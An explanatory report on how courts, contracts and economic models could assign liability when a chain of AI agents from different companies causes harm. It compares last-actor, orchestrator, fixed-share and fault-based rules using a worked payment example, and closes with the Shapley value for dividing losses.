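# Who should bear the fault when a chain of AI agents causes harm

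## What a positional fault rule is

A positional fault rule is a default that assigns fault, or the loss itself, by a party's place in a sequence of acts, before anyone examines in detail how each party behaved. In rear-end collisions, for example, many courts begin by presuming that the driver behind was at fault. A rule of this kind could also apply to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. Companies now let these agents hand work to one another, forming a chain in which each agent acts on what an earlier one handed over. When a chain harms somebody, a court or a contract has to settle who pays, and quite possibly no human was watching when it went wrong.

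### How work passes along a chain

Many chains start with an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, chooses specialist agents, or subagents, to do the parts, and combines their results. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of automated code review. One subagent looks for security holes, another checks whether the tests cover the new code, two more look at style and architecture, and the orchestrator merges their reports into one review.

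Handoffs between agents are a weak point. If the security agent finds a flaw that matters for the architecture agent's work, it has to report the flaw through the orchestrator. Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs, critical details are often lost or reduced to a summary. It is then hard to say which agent made the mistake, because the specialist reported the flaw, the orchestrator shortened the report, and the next agent worked from what it received. A rule that assigns fault by position is appealing partly because it settles such cases.

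Some chains have no orchestrator. In a pipeline for security alerts, a triage agent may classify each alert, a router may forward it to an investigating agent, and another agent may decide on the response. In other systems, agents read and write to a common database with nobody in charge. A rule that assigns fault to the orchestrator can't be applied to these chains, and it can be hard to tell which agent acted last when several write at once.

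Tools, meaning software that an agent calls, such as a calendar or a bank's interface, complicate the picture less than one might expect. Developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol and to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a separate standard that Google launched in April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "client" agent that formulates a task and a "remote" agent that acts on it. In its hiring example, a manager's agent asks specialist agents to find candidates, and another agent later helps with the background checks.

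The two agents need not belong to the same company. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents can use the card to delegate work to it without a human arranging the handoff. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard, and it is used in production in supply chains and financial services. On Huawei phones, the company's assistant can use A2A to start a call in WeChat, which belongs to Tencent, so even a very short chain can involve two companies.

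An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and would pay for its fault. A chain may have fewer operators than agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, has five roles: the shopping agent, the provider of the payment credentials, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, and a trusted screen on which the user gives consent. One company may fill several or all of these roles, and whoever fills a role may delegate its duties to someone else. If a single company runs the whole chain, it pays under every rule that charges someone in the chain, so the choice of rule hardly matters to the victim. When work passes from one company to another, different rules can make different companies pay.

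### Why the question is which operator pays

Software owns nothing and cannot pay damages, but this has so far caused courts little trouble. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. According to Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, the judge punished the lawyers and their firm, while ChatGPT's provider, OpenAI, bore no responsibility because the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information.

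Section 1714.46 of California's civil code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. In a chain of AI agents, every defendant will therefore argue that another company was at fault.

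*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs), concludes that new statutes have not yet settled how to allocate responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. It contrasts a chatbot that drafts an email, which the user reads before deciding whether to send it, with agents whose causal chains are long, branching and partly opaque. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses corporate law as a model. When many people contribute to a decision and no single one may be fully responsible, the law can hold the firm liable as one entity instead of its individual employees. This works well inside a firm, but a chain that runs through three companies has no single firm to hold liable unless a contract or a statute creates something similar.

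### The candidate rules

A hypothetical from Gabison and Xian shows how far the candidates differ. A customer hires ABC Corp. to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. ABC's AI system engages Delivery Express's AI system to fly the cake to Utah and Drone Delivery's AI system to take it from the airport to the door. The drone malfunctions and drops the package on a passer-by, who sues the customer and all three companies.

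Under a last-actor rule, the operator of the agent whose act immediately preceded the harm bears the loss, so Drone Delivery pays. Applying the rule requires knowing only the order of events.

An orchestrator rule makes ABC pay, whichever agent erred. It resembles vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job. But vicarious liability normally doesn't cover harm caused by independent contractors, and the agents in a chain will often belong to contractors, so an orchestrator rule would go further than the existing doctrine.

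The rule of the earliest decisive error assigns fault to the operator whose agent made the first mistake that, if corrected, would have prevented the harm. If ABC's system recorded the wrong weight for the cake and the drone failed under the load, ABC is at fault, even though its agent finished its part before the drone took off. If the drone simply broke down, Drone Delivery is at fault. This rule is only half positional, because somebody must find the errors before their order matters. Engineers call that search failure attribution, which means using the record of a run to find which agent and which step caused it to fail.

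Fixed shares divide the loss by percentages set in advance for each role. The United Kingdom has such a rule for scams in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), in force since October 2024, the firm that sent the payment reimburses the victim, and the firm that received it pays the sending firm 50% of that sum. The percentage is the same no matter which firm was more careless. The rule covers fraud rather than agent errors, but the same structure could easily apply to them. For example, ABC might owe 40% of any loss, and each carrier 30%.

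With shares by fault, also called comparative fault, a court examines what each party did and then sets each party's percentage of the liability. This is not a positional rule, but it is the obvious baseline for judging positional rules, which exist to avoid such a careful inquiry. The inquiry is expensive. Gabison and Xian note that courts do not favour dividing liability among the providers of a mixed system according to their contribution to the harm, because the contributions are hard to estimate. When courts cannot separate the causes, they fall back on joint and several liability.

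Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any liable party. If a court held Delivery Express liable along with the others, the passer-by could collect the full amount from it. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share of the damages. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, call this "non-joint" liability, which is perhaps a better term because "several" is used inconsistently. A note in an open law casebook, H2O's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, explains that "severally" liable traditionally meant liable for the full amount at common law, but some jurisdictions now use "several" to mean liable only for one's own share.

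Any of these rules can be strict or based on negligence. Strict liability does not require proof that anyone was careless, so under a strict last-actor rule Drone Delivery pays however well it maintained its drones. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Care here means costly effort that makes harm less likely, such as testing an agent, checking its output or keeping logs. Gabison and Xian point out that if a system is too opaque for anyone to reconstruct what happened, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, and then a negligence rule works much like a strict one.

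### Whom the victim collects from, and who bears the loss

"The orchestrator's operator should pay" can mean that the victim may collect from that operator, or that the operator should still be out of pocket after all claims are settled. Recourse connects the two. It is a claim that the party that paid the victim makes against others in the chain, and lawyers also call it contribution or indemnity.

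The British scam rule illustrates the difference. If a victim loses £10,000 and the sending firm does not deduct the permitted excess of up to £100, the victim collects the full £10,000 from that firm, normally within five business days. The victim does not need to pursue the receiving firm. The sending firm then recovers £5,000 from the receiving firm, so the two firms share the loss equally.

Joint and several liability works in a similar way if the law allows contribution. Kornhauser and Revesz explain that a defendant who has paid more than its share of the damages can recover from those who have paid less than theirs, and that the law usually sets the shares equally or by comparative fault. Suppose three companies are liable for a $90,000 injury, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the fault, and the victim collects everything from the company with 10%. With equal shares, that company recovers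 $60,000 from the other two and bears $30,000. With shares by fault, it recovers $81,000 and bears $9,000, and the victim receives $90,000 in both cases.

This separation fails when a company goes bankrupt. If the company with 60% of the fault has no money, several liability leaves the victim $54,000 short. Joint and several liability requires the companies that can still pay to cover that $54,000.

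Some arguments look stronger than they are because they confuse who must compensate the victim with who finally bears the loss. Gabison and Xian object that liability on the orchestrator alone gives no incentive to improve the subagents. That seems right if the orchestrator's operator bears the loss, but it is much less clear if the operator can recover the money from the company whose subagent erred, provided that company is solvent and somebody can prove the error. They would have AI providers and users divide liability by contract, but add that legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable unless a contract provides otherwise. Companies would negotiate their contracts with that default rule as the starting point.

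The loss may also stay with the customer instead of falling on anyone in the chain. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press report, says that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client. The European Union's new product liability directive may not help. It extends the definition of a product to software and, according to the European Parliament's summary, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to persons but, as ActuIA reports, not for lost money, such as a payment sent to the wrong account.

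### Conclusive rules and presumptions

A positional rule can settle who is at fault, or it can set a starting assumption that evidence may rebut. Hawaii's rules of evidence, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions*, distinguish the two. They define a presumption as a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires a court to make once some other fact is established. A conclusive presumption, which Hawaii does not count as a presumption, requires the court to accept the assumption "regardless of the strength of the opposing evidence".

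In the cake case, the established fact would be that Drone Delivery's agent acted last, and the assumed fact would be that Drone Delivery was at fault. If the last-actor rule is a presumption, the company can avoid liability by proving that ABC's system gave it the wrong weight. If the rule is conclusive, the company is liable to the passer-by despite that proof, though it might still use the proof to seek recourse from ABC. The two versions can give the same result when the evidence is missing, because a company that cannot prove its excuse is liable under both.

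The value of a right to rebut therefore depends on the records. AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability. Its signed records cover what the user authorised and what each role saw, and the signers cannot later disown them. Yet the specification leaves dispute resolution and the delegation of authority from one shopping agent to another out of scope, which is a large gap for a chain of agents.

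### A payment to the wrong account

The following small example uses invented numbers to compare the rules. One company runs an orchestrator that prepares a payment, and another runs the payment agent that sends it. An outside customer may lose money.

Before handing over the payment, the orchestrator can run a check that costs its operator $10. The check lowers the chance that the payment names the wrong account from 0.20 to 0.10.

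A wrong account triggers a warning, and the payment agent can then run its own check, which costs its operator $200 and prevents any loss. If it skips the check, half of the flagged payments go astray, costing the customer $1,000 each. The orchestrator's operator must decide whether to spend its $10 before anyone knows whether the account is wrong, while the payment agent's operator decides whether to spend the $200 only after a warning.

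## Economic models of prevention when parties act in sequence

Economists judge a liability rule by how it leads people to behave before an accident. They add up what everyone spends on care and the cost of the harm that still happens, and who pays matters to them only because it affects that total. In the payment example, if neither operator checks, one payment in five names the wrong account and half of those lose $1,000, an average of $100 per payment. If only the orchestrator's operator checks, the average is $10 + 0.10 × $500 = $60. If only the payment agent's operator checks, it is 0.20 × $200 = $40. If both check, it is $10 + 0.10 × $200 = $30, the lowest of the four totals, so a good rule gives both operators a financial reason to check.

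### Why the order of moves matters

In the textbook model of accidents, both parties choose their level of care at the same time. Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, gives a numerical example. An injurer can spend 3 on care, a victim can spend 2, and an accident costs the victim 100. The chance of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. The total expected cost of care and accidents is lowest, at 11, when both take care, and an ordinary negligence rule leads both to do so. The injurer spends 3 to avoid an expected liability of at least 12. The victim, who must then bear any remaining loss, spends 2 to cut the expected loss from 10 to 6.

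The result is worse when one party moves first and the law requires the other to make up for its mistakes. In Visscher's analysis, a victim who moves first will usually take too little care, and the injurer takes more care than would otherwise be sensible and bears the extra cost. The long-standing doctrine of last clear chance is a rule of this kind. It goes back to the English case *Davies v Mann* and puts the loss on whoever had the final opportunity to avoid it.

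Steven Shavell's article *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (1983) models cases in which one party acts and the other sees what it did before deciding whether to take care. Shavell's principle is that a liability rule works if it gives the second party a reason to be careful after a careful first party, but not after a careless one. A first party that can count on the second to prevent the accident has little reason to be careful. If it expects no such help and will have to pay for the accident, it takes care, and the second party then does too. The drawback is that if the first party is careless anyway, the second party does not take care just when its care would be most useful.

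### The payment example under strict liability

Shavell modelled a victim and an injurer. The extension of his principle to two operators and an outside customer is this report's own, as are all the figures in the payment example. In the example, liability is strict, so the customer always gets the money back. Both operators know the figures, and for now they have no contract with each other about checking.

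Under a last-actor rule, the payment agent's operator compares a $200 check with an expected loss of $500 and checks every flagged payment. No money goes astray, so the orchestrator's operator owes nothing whether or not it checks, and it skips its $10 check. The total cost is $40. The waste is hard to see from outside because it consists of expensive late checks that a cheap early check would have made unnecessary.

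Making the orchestrator's operator liable produces the opposite failure. The payment agent's operator never checks, because it will not spend $200 to prevent a loss that another company must cover. The orchestrator's operator does check, because spending $10 cuts its expected liability from $100 to $50, but some errors still get through. The expected total cost is $60, made up of the $10 check and $50 in remaining losses.

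An equal split leads to the same result as the last-actor rule. After a warning, half of the expected loss is $250, which is more than the $200 cost of checking, so the payment agent's operator checks. That leaves no losses to split, so the orchestrator's operator skips its check, and the total is $40.

No other fixed percentage does better. The payment agent's operator checks only if its share of the $500 exceeds $200, or 40%. Above 40%, its checks leave no loss to share, so the other operator has no reason to check. Below 40%, the late checks stop and the total rises to $60. (At exactly 40%, the payment agent's operator is indifferent, so it would be risky to base a rule on that figure.) The result is the same whether lawmakers set the percentage by custom or by a formula such as the Shapley value, which averages each party's contribution to the loss. The problem is milder when late checks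 are imperfect. Britain's equal split for bank-transfer scams may work tolerably because neither bank can stop every scam, so both still have some losses to share and some reason to prevent them.

Shavell's principle suggests a conditional rule: the last actor is liable if the first party took care, and otherwise the first party is liable. If the orchestrator's operator checks, the payment agent's operator is liable and therefore checks flagged payments. If the orchestrator's operator skips its check, the payment agent's operator is not liable and does nothing. The orchestrator's operator would then face an expected liability of $100, so it spends $10 on the check instead. Both operators therefore check, and the total cost is $30.

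This depends on the payment agent's operator knowing, when the warning arrives, whether the first check took place. If it can't tell, it can't match its behaviour to the other operator's, and in the only equilibrium both operators check some of the time. The orchestrator's operator checks four times in seven, and the payment agent's operator checks nine flagged payments in ten. The average cost is then about $38.60, which removes nearly all of the advantage over the last-actor rule. To keep that advantage, the next agent's operator needs the record before it acts, so a log that a court can read a year later is not enough.

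### When some first parties err anyway

The conditional rule gives the first party a reason to check by allowing a preventable loss to happen if it doesn't. This is harmless as long as every first party checks, but some will not. An operator may misunderstand the rule, or pay for a check that silently fails. Suppose a fraction of first parties never check, whatever the rule. Each of their payments costs $100 on average under the conditional rule, because the payment agent's operator sees the missing check, knows that it isn't liable and lets the payment through. The average cost over all payments is then $30 plus $70 times that fraction.

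The last-actor rule costs $40 whatever the fraction, because no first party checks under it. The two rules cost the same when the fraction is one in seven, and above that the last-actor rule is better, though cruder. One in seven does not seem high for a market with many small operators and new software, and this is probably the best economic argument for making the last actor pay.

A better rule would keep the last actor's motive and give the first party a separate one. Suppose the payment agent's operator is liable for all losses, and the orchestrator's operator pays a charge of $200 for each flagged error it hands on, whether or not the customer loses money. The payment agent's operator checks every flagged payment, as before. The orchestrator's operator now expects to pay 0.20 × $200 = $40 if it skips its check and $10 + 0.10 × $200 = $30 if it makes the check, so it checks. The charge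 only transfers money between parties, and the true cost is $30. If a fifth of first parties always err, their payments cost $40 each instead of $100, because the late check still happens. The average is then $32, the lowest possible with such first parties in the market.

The flat charge per error resembles marginal cost liability, which Donald Wittman proposed in *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (1981). As Visscher describes it, a careless first party pays for the additional care that its mistake forces on the second party, along with any loss that remains after the second party has taken that care. A second party that fails to respond is liable for the loss itself. In the payment example, skipping the first check doubles the number of warnings and adds 0.10 × $200 = $20 to the other operator's costs. If the first operator must pay that $20 when it skips the check, it has a reason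 to spend $10 on the check instead. Wittman's version charges only careless first parties, so someone has to establish carelessness. The flat charge per error needs no such inquiry because it applies to careful and careless operators alike.

The charge also doesn't have to be exact. Anything above $100 per flagged error is enough to make the orchestrator's operator check, so the charge could still work if the late check's cost were underestimated by almost half. A more serious weakness is that the payment agent's operator can profit from false alarms if it both raises the flags and collects the money. Someone else would have to audit the flags or receive the money.

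Here are the rules together, with average costs per payment:

| Rule | All first parties respond to the rule | A fifth never check | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor pays | $40 | $40 | Which agent acted last |
| Orchestrator's operator pays | $60 | $68 | Who ran the orchestrator |
| Equal split | $40 | $40 | Which operators took part |
| Last actor pays only if the first took care; otherwise the first pays | $30 | $44 | Whether the first check took place, in time for the second party to know |
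| $200 charge per flagged error handed on; last actor pays losses | $30 | $32 | Every flagged error, including harmless ones, and the rough cost of a late check |

Tort law has trouble imposing the charge in the last row, because a court awards damages only after a loss and this charge is due even when the late check prevents one. According to Visscher, Wittman argues that criminal law fills the gap. For example, a driver pays a fine for speeding even if everyone else avoids a crash. Visscher points out that this does not help when the first party's mistake is not an offence, which will be true of most mistakes by an orchestrator. A contract between operators could impose the charge instead, by setting a price for each faulty handoff.

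For cases where fines aren't available, Visscher proposes dividing the loss by fault as a second-best. Wittman thought this would fail because at least one party's share would be too small to motivate it. The payment example supports Wittman as it stands, because a careful last actor prevents every loss and leaves the careless first party with a share of zero. The result changes if the late check misses some errors, so that a flagged payment still loses $60 on average after the check. If the orchestrator's operator skipped its own check, it is the only party at fault and pays the $60. Skipping then costs it 0.20 × $60 = $12 on average, so it buys the $10 check. The check becomes worth buying once the average remaining loss reaches $50. Visscher's proposal can therefore work when the last party's check misses some errors, and it is weakest when the last party can pay to catch them all.

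### The cheapest cost avoider

A much older answer, from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is to put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. This rule is appealing because it is intuitive and because a legislator might identify that party once for a whole class of cases. It works well if only one party can help prevent the accident, or if either party could prevent it alone.

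The payment example shows how making the cheaper avoider pay can go wrong. When only one operator checks, the orchestrator's $10 check prevents an expected $50 of losses, or 20 cents for each dollar saved, while the payment agent's check costs 40 cents for each dollar saved. The orchestrator's operator is the cheaper avoider by this measure, but making it pay leads to the worst of the totals above, $60, because its check stops only half of the errors. The payment agent's operator could achieve a lower total alone, $40. Neither choice reaches the best total, $30, which requires both operators to take care.

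The cheapest avoider can also change partway through a sequence of events. Visscher gives the example of a driver getting out of a parked car. Looking in the mirror first takes almost no effort, far less than all other traffic would need to keep its distance from parked cars. But once the driver has opened the door without looking, an approaching road user may be the cheapest avoider. Courts have disagreed about which moment counts. In the Canadian case *McKee v. Malenfant*, somebody negligently left a truck standing on a highway, another driver ran into it, and the court held the moving driver liable. A Lithuanian court decided the opposite in a very similar case, in which a car hit an unlit combine harvester.

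Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, points out that the standard economic model assumes that all parties know the legal standard and each other's costs, and that courts never err. Cirace relaxes these assumptions by sorting accidents according to whether the parties act together or in sequence and whether they are certain of the facts. If the second mover knows that the first was careless, the first mover has an advantage, much as under the last-actor rule. If instead the first mover can only foresee that the second may be careless, the first mover is at a disadvantage, as when a manufacturer has to design a product for buyers who will misuse it. If the parties don't know which of them could avoid the accident most cheaply, Cirace argues that both should take more care than the usual standard requires, provided that care is cheap. This last case resembles agents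 from different companies that have just found each other through a public directory, since each operator knows little about its partner's tests and even less about what they cost.

*Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) divides the concept into several roles, including the party that creates the least risk, the party that can reduce risk most cheaply, the party that can most cheaply cut back the activity itself, and the party that can best bear a loss. These may be different parties, in which case no single assignment of the loss serves every purpose. In a chain of payment agents, for example, the orchestrator's operator decides how many payments to attempt, while a large payment company could probably absorb a $1,000 loss more easily than a start-up.

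When an accident happens although everyone was careful, most legal rules put the whole loss on one side. Carbonara and colleagues propose sharing it, which they find can be better when policy goals conflict or when the parties are similarly able to avoid risk, even if neither is risk-averse. Because the parties share a loss only when neither was negligent, a careless party still pays for its carelessness. Sharing losses regardless of negligence would dilute care, which is the traditional objection to sharing and what happened with the equal split above. But the proposal requires someone to judge how each party behaved, which the positional rule was meant to avoid.

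### Teams, and the stakes of the last mover

Splitting a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it, just as splitting the proceeds of joint work weakens the incentive to work. Bengt Holmström explained why in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard is the temptation to make less effort when others bear part of the cost. In his model, several people contribute to a joint product, nobody can observe their efforts separately, and they divide all the proceeds among themselves. For everyone to work as hard as is worthwhile, each member would have to gain a full dollar from every dollar their effort adds, but the shares have to add up to one. Two equal partners each keep only 50 cents of every dollar they add, so both stop while further effort would still be worth more than it costs.

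Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that members' payments add up to the value of what the team produces. If an outsider can withhold money from the whole team when the result falls short, each member can face the full consequences of its own slackness. Ordinary damages don't do this because the liable parties together pay only what the victim lost. In the payment example, a state that collected the $200 charge would be the outsider.

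If the charge goes to the payment agent's operator instead, the payments between the operators balance, and the rule still works because the warning reveals something about the first party's work before the second party acts. Acting in sequence can therefore make prevention easier as well as harder. Lülfesmann finds in *Team Production, Sequential Investments, and Stochastic Payoffs* that two parties who invest one after the other can reach the efficient result by contract even when the return is very uncertain. A simple option contract suits efforts that substitute for each other, and a linear incentive contract suits efforts that complement each other, meaning that each raises the value of the other.

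Whether a party's position should matter in a longer chain depends on the same distinction. *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006), by Eyal Winter, asks how a principal, such as a company that hires several contractors, can get all of them to make an effort at the lowest total reward. Winter (2024) sets out the basic version for a lecture course in *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production*. In this version, n agents act in order, each seeing what the earlier ones did, and the project succeeds only if every task succeeds. An agent that makes an effort bears a cost c, and its task is certain to succeed. If it shirks, its task succeeds with probability a, which is less than one. The principal pays agent i a reward v only if the whole project succeeds.

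The required reward follows from asking what agent i loses by shirking. Assume that everyone before it has made an effort. If it does too, and the later agents follow, the project is certain to succeed and agent i receives v − c. If it shirks, the later agents see that success has become less likely. Their rewards are only just large enough to motivate them when nobody has shirked, so they shirk as well. There are now n − i + 1 shirkers, counting agent i, and the project succeeds with probability a^(n−i+1). Agent i therefore makes an effort if

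v − c ≥ v × a^(n−i+1), which means v ≥ c/(1 − a^(n−i+1)).

With three agents, c = 1 and a = 0.5, the first agent needs a reward of 1/(1 − 0.125) ≈ 1.14, the second needs 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33 and the third needs 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Each needs slightly more than this for effort to be its only sensible choice. The last agent needs the most because no later agent can respond to its shirking. The first is easier to motivate because if it shirked, the other two would shirk as well.

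If no agent could see what the others had done, one agent's shirking would not lead others to shirk, and each of the three would need a reward of 2, for a total of 6 instead of 4.48. Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, uses the same mechanism to explain why firms might move workers from private offices into open rooms, because workers who can see each other's effort may be cheaper to motivate. In a chain of agents, logs passed along with the work would let each agent see what earlier agents had done.

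A penalty for failure motivates in the same way as a reward for success, so these figures can be read as stakes in a liability rule, with about 45% of the total on the last operator. That gives some support to a rule that puts the largest share of the damages on the last operator, but not all of them. Holmström's problem also returns. Effort by all three operators costs 3 in total and removes a 7/8 chance of failure, so it is worthwhile if failure costs more than 3.43. But the stakes needed to motivate them add up to 4.48. If the harm is between those two figures, no fixed division of the damages will make all three careful.

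The case for heavier stakes at the end disappears when returns to effort diminish. In Winter's example, the project succeeds with probability 0 if nobody makes an effort, 1/3 if one agent does, 1/2 if two do and 7/12 if all three do. The first effort adds 1/3 and the third only 1/12. An agent that shirks no longer discourages those who follow, because their effort becomes more valuable. They still make the effort, so shirking reduces the chance of success by only 1/12. This is true at every position in the sequence, so each agent needs the same reward of 12c.

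Which case describes a chain of AI agents depends on the task. If one agent writes a database query, another runs it and a third reports the figures, an error at any step spoils the result, and Winter's basic model fits reasonably well. Repeated checks for the same error have diminishing returns. In the payment example, the early check saves $50 if nobody checks later but only $20 if somebody does. A rule that gave the last operator the largest share in every chain would be right for tasks like the database query but arbitrary for repeated checks.

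Winter's results can also guide how a company designs a chain. If agents differ in their cost of effort, the principal saves money by putting those with the lowest cost last, where the required reward is the largest multiple of that cost. Tasks in which shirking does the most damage also belong near the end. In *Optimizing successive incentives*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2025) study processes in which each success gives the next agent a chance to invest. They look for ways to divide the total value that maximise everyone's expected welfare rather than the principal's savings. They prove that a simple rule can support the best pattern of investment, and conclude that simple rewards that emphasise short-term incentives can serve long-term goals. Their agents create value together and harm nobody outside, so the result applies only loosely to liability.

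### When the companies can pass the cost on

So far the two operators in the payment example had no contract about checking. If they can make one, the ranking of the rules changes. Under the last-actor rule, the payment agent's operator spends an average of $40 per payment, but would spend only $20 if the orchestrator's operator checked first. It would therefore pay $15 for a check that costs the other company $10. Under the orchestrator rule, the orchestrator's operator would pay $200 for each late check, because this would cut its own total from $60 to $30. The operators reach the best outcome under either rule. This is an example of the Coase theorem, under which parties that can bargain freely arrive at an efficient arrangement wherever the law first puts the loss. Economists usually set the theorem aside for accidents because a driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian, but companies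 whose agents work together every day can negotiate.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this reasoning to the AI industry. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. The chatbot sometimes causes harm, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then choose their own safety investment before competing for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In the main version of the model, only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

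The provider still invests in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the benefit through bargaining, and it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each gains customers from the others. When the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but never by enough to reduce total safety.

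Tsoy then makes the provider liable in the model. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its access fees to cover the cost, and all investments and profits stay the same. If the law adds new liability, accidents become more expensive, which makes safety more valuable, but the whole business becomes less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it. The first effect is larger if investment can prevent most of the added cost.

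Taken at face value, this would make the choice between a last-actor rule and an orchestrator rule almost irrelevant, but the assumptions are demanding. In the version where the provider is liable, the two sides bargain over the firm's safety investment as well as the fee, because the provider wants the firm to do its part. This assumes that the provider can verify the investment. The model also assumes that the firms are identical and that nobody goes bankrupt, and it leaves out catastrophic harm. A large bank and its regular payment processor may come close to meeting these conditions. Two agents that have just connected through a standard protocol, with no negotiated terms between their owners, do not, so the legal default is likely to remain in place for them.

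Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study companies that can agree on how to divide revenue but can't bind each other to a level of effort. A generalist builds a model to some level of safety, and a specialist then raises that level for a particular use. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, while each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution. A regulator may set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company. The model doesn't include liability, but a floor for one company resembles it fairly closely because it assigns a burden by position in the chain.

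In their simplest example, the final level of safety without regulation is 0.5. With the revenue split equally, the generalist and the specialist each contribute 0.25 and earn 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then requires only the specialist to deliver a final level of at least 0.49, slightly below what the product already achieves. The generalist can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to almost zero, and the product becomes slightly less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the two companies share the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety in this way.

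Floors on both companies can instead raise safety. With a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and, with revenue again split equally, each company earns 0.25. Both would have liked to promise this effort from the start, but the specialist would have done better by cutting back when its turn came. Regulation makes the promise credible by ruling that out. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

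In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either side never lowers total safety, although a strict one may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's stylised costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. How the downstream company responds also seems to matter. Laufer's specialist, if unregulated, adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so a generalist that cuts back on safety ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A minimum standard for the specialist removes that penalty. Tsoy's downstream firms instead top up safety to a target of their own. The provider can already rely on them to fill the gap, so a weak standard gives it nothing new to exploit.

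An operator in a chain of agents could find out how the last agent tests what it receives. If that agent runs the same fixed set of tests on everything, a new duty on its operator alone may tempt the companies upstream to do less to prevent harm. If it already keeps testing until the output meets a set standard, those companies have probably cut back as far as they will. Laboratory experiments can test whether people in these positions behave as the models predict.

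## Formulas for dividing a loss by causal contribution

When a chain of errors causes a loss, each company will argue in court that its own contribution was small. Game theory has a standard formula for measuring these contributions. For a sequence of acts, it gives definite answers that rarely support the last-actor rule, but it requires facts that perhaps nobody recorded.

### The Shapley value

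Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together. To apply it to a loss, one starts with no wrongdoers, adds them one at a time, and records how much harm each one adds. These amounts depend on the order, so one repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each wrongdoer. Each wrongdoer pays its average, and the payments always add up to the whole loss.

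In symbols, let v(S) be the harm that a set S of the parties would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly. With n parties, party i pays

x_i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every set S that includes i, and s is the number of parties in S. The second bracket is the harm that i adds to the others in S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those others come before i.

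Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the formula to wrongdoers who injure a victim one after another. In their sequential liability game, each act adds harm that would not have occurred without all the earlier acts. For example, A parks dangerously, B crashes into A's car, and C then hits B, who is standing in the road inspecting the damage.

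Suppose three agents with different operators make successive errors. The first error costs a customer 20, the second adds 40 and the third adds 60, for a total of 120. Without the first error the other two would have cost nothing. The first and third alone would have cost only 20, because the third does harm only after the second. The six possible orders of counting give these amounts:

| Order of counting | First operator adds | Second operator adds | Third operator adds |
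|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Ferey and Dehez give a shortcut to the same result, which is to split each increment equally among the party that added it and everyone before it. The first operator bears the initial 20 alone, the first two split the 40, and all three split the 60, so they pay 60, 40 and 20 in total. If each operator paid only for the harm it added, they would pay 20, 40 and 60 instead. Ferey and Dehez think this could be unfair, since there would have been no harm without the first error.

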